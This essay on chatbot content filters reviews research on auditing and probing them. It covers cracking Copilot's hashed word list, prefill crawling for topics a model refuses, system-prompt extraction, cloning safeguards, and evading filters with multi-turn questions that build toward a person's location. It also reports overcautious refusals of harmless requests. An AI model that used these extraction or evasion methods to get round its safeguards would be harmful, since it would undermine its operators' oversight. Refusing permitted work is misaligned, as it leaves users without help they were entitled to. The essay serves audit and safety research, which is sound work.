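The bots never replied angrily, and the trolls tended to get bored and give up. Foote and colleagues suggest that a calm reply offers little reward to someone who wants a reaction. This is plausible, but half of the conversations had at most three messages from each side, so plenty of people who weren't trolling also left quickly.

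In the first of the study's two waves, the bot quoted the removed comment and asked why the user had written it, and many people found it condescending. For the second wave, the researchers made the bot more casual and had it begin with a general question about behaviour online. Hostility fell from 29 to 11 per cent of conversations, and signs of reflection rose from 12 to 34 per cent.

The experiment can't show that the new design made the difference, because the researchers assigned people at random to a bot or the control group within each wave, but not to one wave or the other. The waves ran at different times, and OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 partway through the study. The researchers had also rewritten the invitation. They first told people that an algorithm had flagged their comment as toxic, and about 20 per cent accepted. In the second version, they asked people whether they would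 talk about how they used Reddit, and 9 per cent accepted.

The difference in acceptance could explain much of the improvement. If everyone who accepted had gone on to chat and the paper's percentages had held, 1,000 invitations would have led to about 58 hostile conversations and 24 reflective ones in the first wave, and about 10 hostile and 31 reflective ones in the second. By this rough estimate, the number of reflective conversations changed little, while the number of hostile ones fell sharply. The new bot may have calmed hostile users, or the new invitation may not have interested them because it gave them nothing to argue about. The same redesign might reduce hostility much less on a public chatbot, where nobody needs an invitation.

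In a randomised comparison with a control group, none of the bots measurably changed how toxic people's comments were, or how often moderators removed them, in the four weeks after the original comment was removed. Several participants had told the bot that they wanted to do better. They may have meant it and slipped back, or said it to be polite. They may also have rarely been toxic in the first place, since people with a worse record beforehand were more likely to be hostile to the bot.

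### People who don't appear in the logs

Nearly nine in ten of the people Foote and colleagues invited never took part, and nobody knows how they would have treated the bot. The Roblox recordings are also incomplete. They cover only public servers, so when a player persuaded someone to move to another app, the record ended just as the conversation might have become dangerous. Public collections of chatbot conversations depend on what people are willing to share, which could leave out the nastiest users or, on a site that asks for wild examples, attract them.

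Users who leave in annoyance are also hard to spot in chat logs. If the library bot refuses an innocent question and the reader closes the window, the log shows a short conversation, just as it would if the reader had got a satisfactory answer from the shelf.

For motives, which logs don't record either, the obvious remedy is to ask.

### Why people probe

In the weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models (*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, 2023). They looked for the most active participants in online discussions and asked each to suggest others. The group included professors, software engineers, an artist and an inventory manager at a cannabis farm.

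Most of the interviewees did their probing in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Another described falling into a kind of trance and losing an hour or two to variations on a question they had never planned to ask. In an operator's log, that session would look like a determined attack. Most of the interviewees kept no orderly record of what they had tried, so few could have given a systematic account of what the filter blocked.

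Many also wanted an audience. One had asked ChatGPT to rewrite a rap song in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result. The interviewees borrowed ideas from one another in group chats and on Twitter, and often refused to take credit for them. Some did the work for a living or hoped to be hired to do it. Others worried about the technology. One wanted to show the public that a clever opponent could break the safeguards immediately, so that nobody would believe OpenAI had the problem under control.

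These motives overlap with those of trolls, but several interviewees distinguished embarrassing a machine from hurting a person. One saw no great harm in a rude reply that only the person who provoked it would read. Tricking a bot on social media into insulting other people was different, because the user was then "trolling people indirectly through a bot". Tay and Grok both posted in public, so by this standard their trolls were hurting people.

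None of the 28 interviewees admitted to wanting to cause harm, but this is weak evidence about people who probe filters in general. Inie and colleagues recruited people who discussed their methods openly, and they acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime in an interview. They also define the activity they studied as non-malicious, and call it red teaming after the military practice of playing the enemy. Someone probing a filter to defraud a chatbot's users would fall outside that definition and would be unlikely to volunteer.

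The interviews are also nearly four years old, and the work has since become more professional. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with researchers who study such attacks. Some had come to the subject through competitions or gaps in the technical literature, and one was checking models against the European Union's AI Act. But a common reason for starting was seeing ordinary users get around a chatbot's safeguards and post the conversations online.

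## Audits that recovered hidden word lists and topics

Auditors record each input and its result so that other people can check their findings, which people who probe chatbots for fun seldom do. How much an audit can recover depends mostly on what the auditor has access to. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, had GitHub Copilot's entire word list in coded form. Most auditors can only observe how a live system responds, and some people have asked the chatbot for its rules.

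### Copilot's coded list

GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. According to NYU Tandon's *Banned*, Copilot came with a list of 1,170 words that it would neither respond to nor produce. Many were offensive, but the list also included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist".

GitHub had stored the words as hashes. A hash function turns text of any length into a number of a fixed size. The same word always gives the same number, and the number doesn't contain the word in readable form. Copilot could hash whatever the user typed and check the result against its list, so GitHub didn't have to ship a readable list of slurs.

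The weakness of hashing is that anyone with the list can hash every word in a dictionary and keep the words whose hashes appear on it. Attackers recover weak passwords this way, and Dolan-Gavitt adapted a password-cracking program to do it. Hashing protects a long random password because there are too many possibilities to try, but a language has so few short common words that a computer can try them all almost instantly. Since Copilot came with the hashes, Dolan-Gavitt could test his guesses on his own machine, where GitHub couldn't see or limit them.

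Dolan-Gavitt (2021), in *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format*, published a program for cracking the hashes in Copilot's slur list. Its code shows that each hash was 32 bits long and had no salt, which is extra text added to a word before hashing. A salt defeats precomputed tables of hashes, but it would have helped little here because Copilot would have had to include the salt with the list to check users' words.

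The length of the hash affects how far one can trust the decoded words. A 32-bit number has 2^32, or about 4.29 billion, possible values, so different words sometimes share one. If the function spreads words evenly, the expected number of accidental matches is the number of guesses × 1,170 ÷ 2^32. A dictionary of a million words would produce about 0.27 accidental matches across the whole list. When a common word like "liberal" matches, it is therefore almost certainly a real entry. A billion phrases would produce about 272 accidental matches, enough to make any single odd phrase doubtful. (Copilot's function is a crude one that spreads short words less evenly, so these figures are estimates.)

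Rare slurs and unusual spellings are harder to find because they require a much wider search. Dolan-Gavitt posted a second program, under the name moyix, that tries every string of eleven letters against one hash. There are about 3.7 quadrillion such strings, so on average some 850,000 of them share any given hash value. Nearly all are gibberish, and a person has to pick out the one that GitHub would plausibly have banned. Typing the candidate into Copilot would not confirm the choice, because Copilot compares hashes too and would also block an accidental match. Computing the matches is the easier step, and a commenter on the program reported an improved method that took about a minute on an ordinary processor.

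The list contains exactly 1,170 hashes, but NYU Tandon does not report how many of them Dolan-Gavitt decoded. The decodings are least certain for obscure words and most certain for common ones, which include the political words that made the list newsworthy.

Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries were there to spare GitHub embarrassment more than to protect users. He suspected that, apart from altruism, companies were afraid of becoming "the subject of the next viral thread about AI gone awry". That was a reasonable fear after Tay, but a list designed to prevent embarrassing screenshots will also block many people who aren't trying to produce them. In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a discussion on GitHub, programmers complained that Copilot stopped making suggestions in files that mentioned gender or sex. One worked in the fashion industry, where software has to record whom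 a garment is for. The person who opened the discussion called the behaviour a bug because it was unexpected and undocumented. None of these programmers was trying to map a filter, and they would have had little reason to connect the missing suggestions with a single word in the file if other users hadn't already reported banned words.

### How Citizen Lab tested WeChat

Most operators keep their filters on their own servers, where outsiders can't copy the list. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, faced this problem long before ChatGPT, when it studied censorship in Chinese chat apps. These apps carry messages between people, but a chatbot's input check poses the same problem.

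Citizen Lab's *One App, Two Systems* (2016) describes how researchers send a sample of words through an app and record what happens. WeChat, China's most popular messaging app, didn't notify the sender when it dropped a message, so the researchers needed an account at each end. In June 2016 they used a Chinese account to send a Canadian one 26,821 terms that other Chinese apps had censored, according to Quartz's *China is censoring people's chats without them even knowing about it*. Only the name of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong failed to arrive, and it got through when they repeated the test in August.

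The researchers also tested group chats, where WeChat blocked more of the terms. Without that test, they would have concluded that WeChat hardly censored at all. An audit can therefore miss most of a filter by testing the wrong part of the service, even with a sample of nearly 27,000 words.

Testing words one at a time can miss a filter. Many of WeChat's rules blocked a message only when it contained several particular words together. Testing every combination isn't practical, since 26,821 terms make about 360 million pairs, without counting groups of three. Citizen Lab instead sent the text of news articles, in which sensitive words naturally appear together. When WeChat blocked an article, the researchers could send altered copies to find out which words were responsible.

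Quartz reported on one such test, about China's 2015 crackdown on human-rights lawyers. The researchers found 42 blocked combinations, most of which contained a lawyer's name. WeChat blocked 41 of them only in group chats. The list was probably incomplete, because the researchers would have missed any combination that didn't appear in the articles.

Citizen Lab also tested WeChat, using one account registered to a mainland Chinese phone number and two registered to Canadian numbers. Between 1 January and 15 February 2020, its researchers found 516 blocked keyword combinations directly related to Covid-19, according to BuzzFeed News' *China’s Biggest Messaging App Has Been Censoring Coronavirus Content Since January*. That number depends on how much text they sent and how much WeChat blocked. If a later test found twice as many, the filter might have become stricter, or newspapers might only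 have written more about the virus.

WeChat blocked some criticism of the government, but Citizen Lab's *Censored Contagion* (2020) also lists factual information about the epidemic and neutral references to official efforts that state media had already reported. One blocked combination joined the premier, Li Keqiang, with pneumonia and Wuhan. Li had visited Wuhan in late January, as South China Morning Post's *How WeChat censored even neutral messages about the coronavirus in China* notes. A reader would consider these blocks mistakes, but WeChat may have intended them, to stop all discussion of the leadership's part in the outbreak. A list of what a filter blocks can't show whether the blocks were intended.

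### The names ChatGPT wouldn't write

In late November 2024 a Reddit user asked why ChatGPT couldn't say the name "David Mayer". Other people tried it, got the same error, and started testing more names. Within days they had found six, which Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists as Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, David Mayer and Guido Scorza. Nobody coordinated the testing, and people picked names out of curiosity, but together they did roughly what Citizen Lab had done.

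Users also collected good evidence about where the filter was. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024) reports that ChatGPT began its answer, stopped partway, deleted the text and displayed an error, which is typical of an output check. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the error also appeared when users got ChatGPT to produce the name without typing it in the normal way, so the filter can't have been looking only at the user's message. Developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface had no trouble with the names, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). If OpenAI had trained its models to avoid the names, developers would probably have seen refusals too. The most likely explanation is a short word list applied to ChatGPT's replies.

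Finding out why those names were on the list was much harder. Reporters tested some theories by trying other names that should have been blocked if the theory was right. The New York Times had cited work by Turley and Zittrain, both law professors, in its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, but when 404 Media tried several other writers cited in the case, ChatGPT wrote their names normally. Ars Technica tried Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI for defamation, and his name wasn't blocked either. Some Reddit users suspected David Mayer de Rothschild, but ChatGPT would discuss "David de Rothschild", and he told The Guardian that he had not asked to be removed.

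The best theory was that OpenAI wanted to stop ChatGPT from inventing things about people who had complained. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue because ChatGPT had falsely claimed he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the misconduct. OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment allegation against Turley, though he said that he had never sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Scorza is an Italian lawyer who tests data-protection rules on himself. The theory fits Zittrain less well, since he had no publicly known complaint.

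Techdirt accused Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, of claiming to know the reason for the filter when he was only speculating. Edwards replied in Techdirt's comments that he did know, because the filter dated from the settlement with Hood and existed to prevent false statements. He was more careful in his article, where he wrote that the filter "possibly" began in April 2023 and that the other names were "likely" there because of similar complaints. That wording seems to fit the evidence, which is strong for Hood and circumstantial for the other names.

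OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold information about some people to protect their privacy, and later that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. It fixed that name, but the other five names still produced errors when Entrepreneur retested the list.

People found six names, but the full list could have been considerably longer. They tried famous people, critics of OpenAI and people who had been in court. If the list contained the name of a private person who had quietly asked for removal, only that person or an acquaintance would have been likely to type it.

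Even a list of six names caused problems. ChatGPT couldn't help a teacher sort a class list that contained a David Mayer, and people who shared the name would have had trouble using it at all. Once the names were public, attackers could use them too. Riley Goodside, who worked at the data company Scale AI, showed that a blocked name hidden in an image could make ChatGPT stop without the user understanding why. Ars Technica pointed out that website owners might use a name to keep ChatGPT from reading their pages. Both methods work by deliberately triggering the filter. OpenAI could have reduced the problem by removing the affected sentence and letting the conversation continue.

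### Topics that a model has learned to refuse

Trained refusals don't rely on a list, and a model's makers may not know exactly which topics it will refuse. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tried to map these refusals by having the models suggest topics and then checking each suggestion.

Some systems let a developer write the first words of a model's reply, which the model then continues. Rager and colleagues used this to get the model to start listing subjects it avoids. They then used each subject it named to start another list, repeating the process to find more.

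A model can easily name a topic that it would in fact discuss, so the researchers tested each topic before counting it. They had the model write six requests about the topic and sent them back to it as ordinary questions. If it refused at least half the time, either to write the requests or to answer them, they classed the topic as refused. They had first tried putting each topic into a simple question, such as what the model thought of it. That worked for plainly sensitive subjects like fraud, but it missed refusals that depend on the kind of request, such as asking a chatbot about its personal preferences.

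Six requests are enough to identify topics that a model usually refuses, but not borderline ones. If a model refuses questions on a topic 80 per cent of the time, and each refusal is independent of the others, the test will class the topic as refused 98 per cent of the time. If the model refuses only 40 per cent of the time, the test will still class the topic as refused in 46 per cent of cases. At 20 per cent, it will do so about one time in ten, and these errors could add up in a search that tests hundreds of topics. Repeating the test for the doubtful topics would reduce the errors with few extra requests.

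#### A test with a known answer

In most audits, researchers cannot measure what they missed, because only the operator knows the full list. Rager and colleagues avoided this problem by testing Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose makers have published the data they used to train its refusals. That data covers 36 topics, so the researchers could compare the topics they found with those 36.

The June 2025 version of Rager and colleagues' abstract says their method found 31 of 36 topics, but the paper's breakdown by category adds up to 30, which matches the 83 per cent it reports elsewhere. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28 and took fewer prompts, and Rager and colleagues call the two methods comparable on this model. Both methods found every topic in the categories for harmful language, malicious uses, misinformation and privacy. Most of the topics that neither found were harmless,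 such as a user sharing a dream or asking for a recommendation, where the makers had trained the model not to talk as if it were human.

This result is still one of the most useful in the literature on hidden filters because it gives a rate of omission. That rate can't be applied to other models, because a company that wanted to conceal its restrictions might train a model not to list them, and Tulu's makers had no such aim.

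#### DeepSeek and a model meant to be uncensored

The main evidence for the more elaborate method comes from DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained further for reasoning. Asking this model directly for its forbidden topics did not reveal its political refusals, but the researchers used the crawler and found that it refused questions about Taiwan, Tibet, human rights, protests, the Chinese political system, Covid-19 and censorship itself. Llama-3.3-70B answered questions on these subjects, so the refusals very probably came from DeepSeek's further training. The researchers tested the model without the separate filters that Ablove and colleagues found around DeepSeek's public chatbot, so an operator who removed those filters would still have a model that refused these questions.

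DeepSeek's model normally writes out some reasoning before it answers. When it refused, it usually left the reasoning blank, so Rager and colleagues asked whether blank reasoning could be a sign of censorship. In a balanced set of 300 replies, 96 per cent of the refusals had blank reasoning, but only 60 per cent of the replies with blank reasoning were refusals. If the set contained 150 of each kind, 144 refusals and 96 answers had no reasoning. Some of those answers were short, and others were longer and followed the official Chinese line. Forcing the reasoning to be blank on 100 harmless questions produced only three refusals. Blank reasoning is therefore a reason to look more closely at a reply, but weak evidence of censorship on its own.

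The researchers also tested a version of the DeepSeek model that Perplexity, an AI search company, had retrained to remove the censorship. Perplexity had checked the retrained model with a fixed set of questions and found no censorship. But companies often compress a model before offering it to customers, storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs more cheaply. The crawler found ten groups of topics that the compressed version refused and the uncompressed version did not. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that customers had been getting the compressed version, and the company fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Even an accurate check of the uncompressed model would not have shown how the compressed one behaved. Operators should test the version they serve, and test it again after any change meant to affect only speed or cost.

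The method works only on systems that let outsiders begin the model's reply. Anthropic's programming interface allowed this at the time, but those for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok did not. It also doesn't show whether a company intended a refusal or the model had generalised too far from its training. That distinction matters a great deal to anyone accusing a company of political censorship, though it may not matter to someone who wants to know what users can't ask. In DeepSeek's case, the comparison with Llama and the consistent pattern of topics are better evidence of intent than any single refusal.

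### Copying a filter without reading its rules

An outsider can find a copy of a filter useful without knowing its rules. Yao and colleagues trained an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to behave like the safeguards of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, using only the replies those systems gave. They report a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 for less than $85 in query fees. They also had a computer with four professional graphics cards.

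Yao and colleagues measured the 0.92 match with a multiple-choice test of values that covers nine philosophical and ethical dimensions. The score doesn't mean that the copy made the same filtering decision as the original 92 times out of 100, because two systems can agree that honesty matters and still disagree about whether to block a violent story. Llama had also been through its own safety training before the experiment, so it might have agreed with ChatGPT on many of these questions from the start. The figure would be easier to interpret alongside the same Llama model's score before any copying.

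The paper's other results show more clearly how close the copies were to the originals. The researchers sent attack messages to both and had separate classifiers score how toxic the replies were. The scores below are from one of these classifiers, Meta's LlamaGuard safety classifier. A lower score means less toxic replies.

| System | Original, jailbreak messages | Copy, jailbreak messages | Original, injection messages | Copy, injection messages |
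|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.164 | 0.219 |
| DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.151 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.213 | 0.253 |

On the jailbreak messages, the copy of ChatGPT's safeguards scored eight times as high for toxicity as ChatGPT itself, and the copy of Qwen3's scored more than five times as high as the original. These copies let through a lot that the originals would have stopped. The copies' scores were much closer to the originals' on the injection messages, which try to override the system's instructions. When GPT-4o did the scoring, all three copies were slightly less toxic than the originals on these messages. The copies also did better on most measures than those the researchers made with two older methods.

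In a separate test, the copies correctly sorted harmful messages from harmless ones in 84 to 90 per cent of cases. A copy that accurate would be a usable filter and might satisfy someone who wanted to steal one for a competing product. It is less useful for reconnaissance, because an attacker needs to know where the original makes mistakes, and an equally accurate copy can make different ones.

It is also unclear what the copies learned to imitate, because a refusal by ChatGPT may come from the model's training or from a separate filter, and this method trains on both without distinguishing them. The method may also miss a filter entirely. The block on names affected people who used ChatGPT directly but not developers using the programming interface, so a copy trained through that interface could not have learned it. Yao and colleagues have shown that an outsider can cheaply train a model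 to refuse many of the same things as a commercial chatbot, but not that an outsider can recover the chatbot's rules.

### Asking the chatbot for its rules

The simplest way to find out a chatbot's instructions is to ask, and it sometimes works. *Οδηγίες συστήματος*, an article on the Greek news site in.gr, describes how Ásgeir Thor Johnson, who calls himself a random guy from Iceland whose hobby is playing with AI, persuaded the most popular chatbots to reveal their system prompts. He published the prompts, which range from 2,300 to 27,000 words.

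Most of the rules concern a chatbot's personality or company policy. Claude's instructions forbid it to reproduce song lyrics, even a single verse, and ChatGPT's forbid certain stock phrases. OpenAI's programming tool Codex must not mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI apparently added that rule after users noticed that ChatGPT had become fixated on goblins, though it looks like something a chatbot might make up.

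A language model can produce a plausible prompt without a real one to copy, so an extracted prompt needs checking. If the model gives the same 10,000 words in several separate conversations, it is probably copying, because an invented prompt would change between attempts. Some extracted prompts can also be compared with a published version. xAI has published Grok's prompts since before Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025. Johnson's collection contains a rule against Grok relying on Musk's opinions or its own earlier answers, and this rule closely resembles the line xAI announced after those posts.

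Word lists and classifiers work separately from the system prompt, so someone who extracted the library bot's prompt, even accurately, would learn nothing about the entries on its word list or the threshold of its classifier.

In January 2026, some X users asked Grok for a data field with a technical-sounding name, and it returned what looked like their secret moderation records. These included a score from 1 to 100 for how offensive the account was and notes on how severely X was limiting its reach. X didn't confirm that the records were real.

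In VICE's *Has Grok Been Tricked Into Revealing What It Really Thinks*, the reporters invented a field name and asked Grok for it. Grok returned a similar set of data and, when asked, supplied a meaning for the made-up abbreviation. This doesn't prove that the first field was also invented, but it means that Grok's answer about the first one was not evidence that it existed. VICE also raised the possibility that Grok was protecting real records by pretending to make things up. No answer from Grok could rule that out, but there is no particular reason to believe it.

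VICE suggested that even invented records might show what Grok had been trained to detect, since they kept mentioning antisemitism, harassment and misinformation. That is possible, but any moderation policy contains these categories, and a model that has read a few such policies could produce them without special training. A better test would be for several people to ask about the same account in separate conversations. If the records were real, everyone should get the same score, apart from any updates in between. If the scores varied widely, Grok would almost certainly be making them up. Even identical scores would be weaker evidence of real records than a change in what X showed its users.

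## Experiments with several sensitive topics at once

A chatbot's classifier scores a message as a whole, so it can block a combination of subjects even if nobody wrote a rule against it, much as WeChat blocked combinations of words. Tests that combine sensitive subjects reveal that a filter may block harmless text because it names many of them, and may miss harm spread over a conversation because it scores each message alone.

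### The arithmetic on the library bot

Suppose a student asks the library bot for novels about slavery, war and suicide, and the classifier gives each subject 0.3 and adds the scores. The total is 0.9, which is over the threshold of 0.8, so the bot sends the student to a member of staff. Any two of the subjects would have scored 0.6 and got an answer. If the classifier took only the highest score, the request would score 0.3, and so would a request that named ten such subjects. That rule never blocks a harmless list, but it also lets through a cruel message made of several mild insults worth 0.3 each. (Real classifiers don't follow either rule exactly, though they can behave like one or the other.)

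Running several filters together has a similar effect. If *n* independent checks each wrongly block a share *p* of harmless messages, together they block 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* of them. With five checks that each wrongly block 2 per cent, this is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6 per cent. The figure would be 10 per cent if no two checks wrongly blocked the same message, and only 2 per cent if they all wrongly blocked the same messages. Real checks probably overlap somewhat, since a violent word can set off more than one.

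*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) gives a real example of mistakes adding up. One system wrongly blocked 3 of 339 harmless sentences, and adding another detector raised the total to 13.

The opposite mistake happens only over several messages. Someone asks the library bot which branch a named librarian works at, which evenings she closes up, when her colleagues leave and where she parks. If each question scores 0.25, the bot lets all four through. The Roblox filter had the same problem with players who worked towards an address one line at a time. Adding up the scores over the conversation would stop the fourth question, when the total reaches 1.0. But a running total never falls, so a student asking about the Second World War, at 0.1 a question, would be cut off at the eighth.

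### Trigger words in harmless sentences

The closest thing to a stacking experiment concerns filters for prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a chatbot's instructions. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) looked for words that are much more common in such attacks than in ordinary requests, then used a language model and three human reviewers to discard the irrelevant ones. They had GPT-4o-mini write 339 harmless sentences using the remaining words and checked them by hand. The resulting set, NotInject, is divided equally among sentences with one, two and three of these words.

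Every sentence is harmless, so any block is a mistake, and the filters made many. A filter from the company ProtectAI blocked a question about whether a programmer could ignore a warning in some code, apparently because of the word "ignore".

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) later ran the same sentences through eight filters for harmful content in general, including one of their own. The table shows how many of the 113 sentences in each group the filters blocked. The results for ProtectAI, GPT-4o and Lakera Guard come from Li and Liu, and the rest from Lek and colleagues.

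| Filter | One trigger word | Two trigger words | Three trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 27 | 59 | 61 |
| GPT-4o, asked to spot attacks | 5 | 16 | 24 |
| Lakera Guard | 11 | 8 | 23 |
| Granite Guardian | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All but one of these filters blocked more sentences with three trigger words than with one. For some, the increase was larger than it would be if each word had an independent chance of triggering the filter. On that assumption, GPT-4o's 5 blocks with one trigger word predict about 14 with three, but it blocked 24. Granite Guardian blocked 12, compared with a predicted 6 or so. ProtectAI's filter blocked 61, close to the predicted 63.

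These comparisons support only limited conclusions because the groups differ in more than the number of trigger words. Everyday questions make up 58 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word but only 19 of those with three, while technical questions rise from 16 to 41. A filter that flagged technical questions more often, regardless of trigger words, would show much the same pattern. Lek and colleagues used the same sentences, so their results have the same problem. The counts are also small, and Lakera Guard's improvement with two trigger words amounts to three sentences.

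A filter that blocks almost nothing also scores well on a set of harmless sentences. Llama Guard 3 blocked only one of the 339 NotInject sentences in both studies, but in Li and Liu's tests it caught only 28 per cent of real attacks. PromptGuard, another of Meta's filters, caught 97 per cent of the attacks but blocked 336 of the 339 harmless sentences. General-purpose language models can do well on the harmless sentences when simply asked to judge the text. *CourtGuard* (2025) tested two such models in two arrangements each, and all four combinations let through more than 90 per cent of the NotInject sentences.

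*PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested whether a higher threshold would prevent false blocks in several designs of injection detector, using harmless texts from outside sources that were hard to tell from attacks. At any threshold that kept the detector accurate overall, every design still blocked well over 10 per cent of these texts. The best detector often scored the texts it wrongly blocked as near-certain attacks, so a higher threshold would have spared few of them. The likely cause, though this is only the paper's hypothesis, is that ordinary discussions of security use the same vocabulary as attacks.

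Lek and colleagues found further signs that a short phrase can dominate the score. They fed the filters test questions a tenth at a time and recorded the score at each step. Most of the existing filters often jumped from a low score to near certainty when an alarming phrase appeared. In one example, the phrase's position in the question could change the verdict. Position would not matter under the library bot's two rules, because a sum and a maximum are the same in any order. Lek and colleagues designed their own filter to avoid such jumps, so they had a reason to look for them in other filters.

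### The experiment on topics that is missing

NotInject combines words associated with one kind of attack. It doesn't show what happens when a harmless message mentions religion, illness and war together, and there seems to be no published experiment that directly varies the number of sensitive topics. The claim that several topics are riskier than one is therefore based on the arithmetic and on an analogy with trigger words.

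The experiment wouldn't be hard to run. With three topics, a researcher could write eight versions of the same request: one with no sensitive topic, three with one topic, three with two, and one with all three. The versions should be about the same length and ask for the same kind of help. If a filter passed religion and illness separately but blocked them together, the combination would have caused the block. The writer who found that Zo objected to a bar mitzvah used the same method with one topic at a time. Testing a hundred requests would take only 800 messages per filter, or a few thousand if the researcher repeated each one to allow for random variation in the chatbot's refusals.

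### Harmless requests that sound alarming

Most tests of wrongful refusal use questions that sound dangerous for a single reason. PHTest, for example, includes questions like how to kill a mosquito. When Lek and colleagues ran its harmless questions through 13 filters, the smaller version of Granite Guardian wrongly blocked 72 per cent of them. The rate was 23 per cent for WildGuard, 20 per cent for the largest Qwen3Guard, 7 per cent for Llama Guard 4 and 2 per cent for the largest ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's low rate again makes it look better than it is, because on tests that mixed harmful and harmless text, its average F1 score, which is lowered by both misses and false blocks, was 36 out of 100, while the best filters scored about 85.

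A model trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse a harmless one that merely resembles them. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the example of asking for the legal way to retrieve documents from an office filing cabinet, which is worded much like a request about stealing them. Its researchers trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 to refuse harmful requests, then tested them on harmless requests reworded to resemble the harmful originals less and less. The models refused less often as the resemblance weakened. If this explanation is right, combining sensitive topics would cause a refusal only when the combination resembled something in the training data, so a request for novels involving three alarming subjects might not be refused.

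Whether a model refuses also depends on what the user wants done with the text. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) gave models a persona and asked them to judge whether texts were offensive. When the prompt did not restrict how they answered, Llama 3 8B wrongly refused 55 per cent of the time and Gemma 2 9B 40 per cent. Wrongful refusals were much less of a problem when the models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. Such a model would be a poor tool for a moderator who needs help sorting abusive comments. But these are small models from 2024, and their refusal rates can't be assumed to hold for the chatbots that companies offer now.

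### Harmless questions that drew toxic replies

In 2022, researchers worried more about the opposite failure, in which an innocent question passed every check and the chatbot answered with abuse. For *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) fed posts from Reddit and from a notoriously hostile politics board on 4chan to two chatbots, BlenderBot-small and TwitterBot. They scored the posts and replies from 0 to 1 with Google's Perspective service, counting scores of 0.5 or above as toxic. With the 4chan posts, a non-toxic post drew a toxic reply in 5.21 per cent of exchanges with BlenderBot-small and 2.68 per cent with TwitterBot.

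The researchers then trained the language model GPT-2 on the posts that had worked and used it to generate 3,000 new queries for each chatbot. A non-toxic query drew a toxic reply in 2.70 per cent of exchanges with BlenderBot-small and 23.47 per cent with TwitterBot. The generated queries were nearly nine times as effective as the original posts against one bot and about half as effective against the other. These percentages are based on all exchanges, including the few in which the generated query was itself toxic; among non-toxic queries alone, the rates were 2.8 and 25.4 per cent.

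Queries counted as "non-toxic" if they scored below 0.5, but some were still provocative, such as a 4chan post that asked the bot why it hated Israel and scored 0.463. Race, gender and politics came up often in the posts that drew toxic replies, but Si and colleagues didn't test whether combining several of these subjects was worse than raising one.

The rates are weak evidence about current chatbots. BlenderBot-small had about 90 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and both bots had learned from large amounts of Reddit conversation. No one seems to have repeated the experiment on current models. The nearest newer figure comes from the experiment by Hu and colleagues, in which nine of the harmless messages, about 1.4 per cent, drew harmful replies. They hadn't trained a program to find the bot's weak points, so comparing the two studies isn't a fair way to measure progress.

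### Filters that read the whole conversation

To test whether filters can detect harm spread over several messages, researchers need harmless conversations of the same length. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) examined a version of an earlier collection, CoSafe, that lacked them. Every conversation that built up gradually to harm had three user messages and every one in the comparison group had one, so a program that only counted messages would have scored perfectly.

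Mishra and colleagues generated 1,200 conversations with eight user messages each. Half became harmful over time, and the other half were harmless counterparts on the same subjects. They then used a language model to reword the conversations and gave each full conversation to GPT-4o-mini and to small versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. All three models scored nearly every harmful conversation higher than nearly every harmless one.

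Only one of the two dedicated filters kept its good results on conversations written by people. On 750 attacks and 222 ordinary chats, Qwen3Guard ranked a harmful conversation above a harmless one 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for Llama Guard 3 and 50 per cent for guessing. Qwen3Guard's score may be a little too high because the attacks and ordinary chats came from different collections, so a filter could partly tell them apart by style. The researchers' own model, trained only on generated conversations, scored 91.9 per cent in one part of the paper and 92.9 in another.

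One signal in that model tracks how much identifying detail a conversation has gathered. It could be higher for the harmless twins than for the harmful conversations, although it seems a sensible way to spot somebody tracing the librarian. Many of the twins were about Marie Curie, Alan Turing and other historical figures, so they could contain more recognisable names and places than the harmful ones, whose targets were fictional. In the library example, the signal might be higher for someone researching a biography than for someone following a member of staff.

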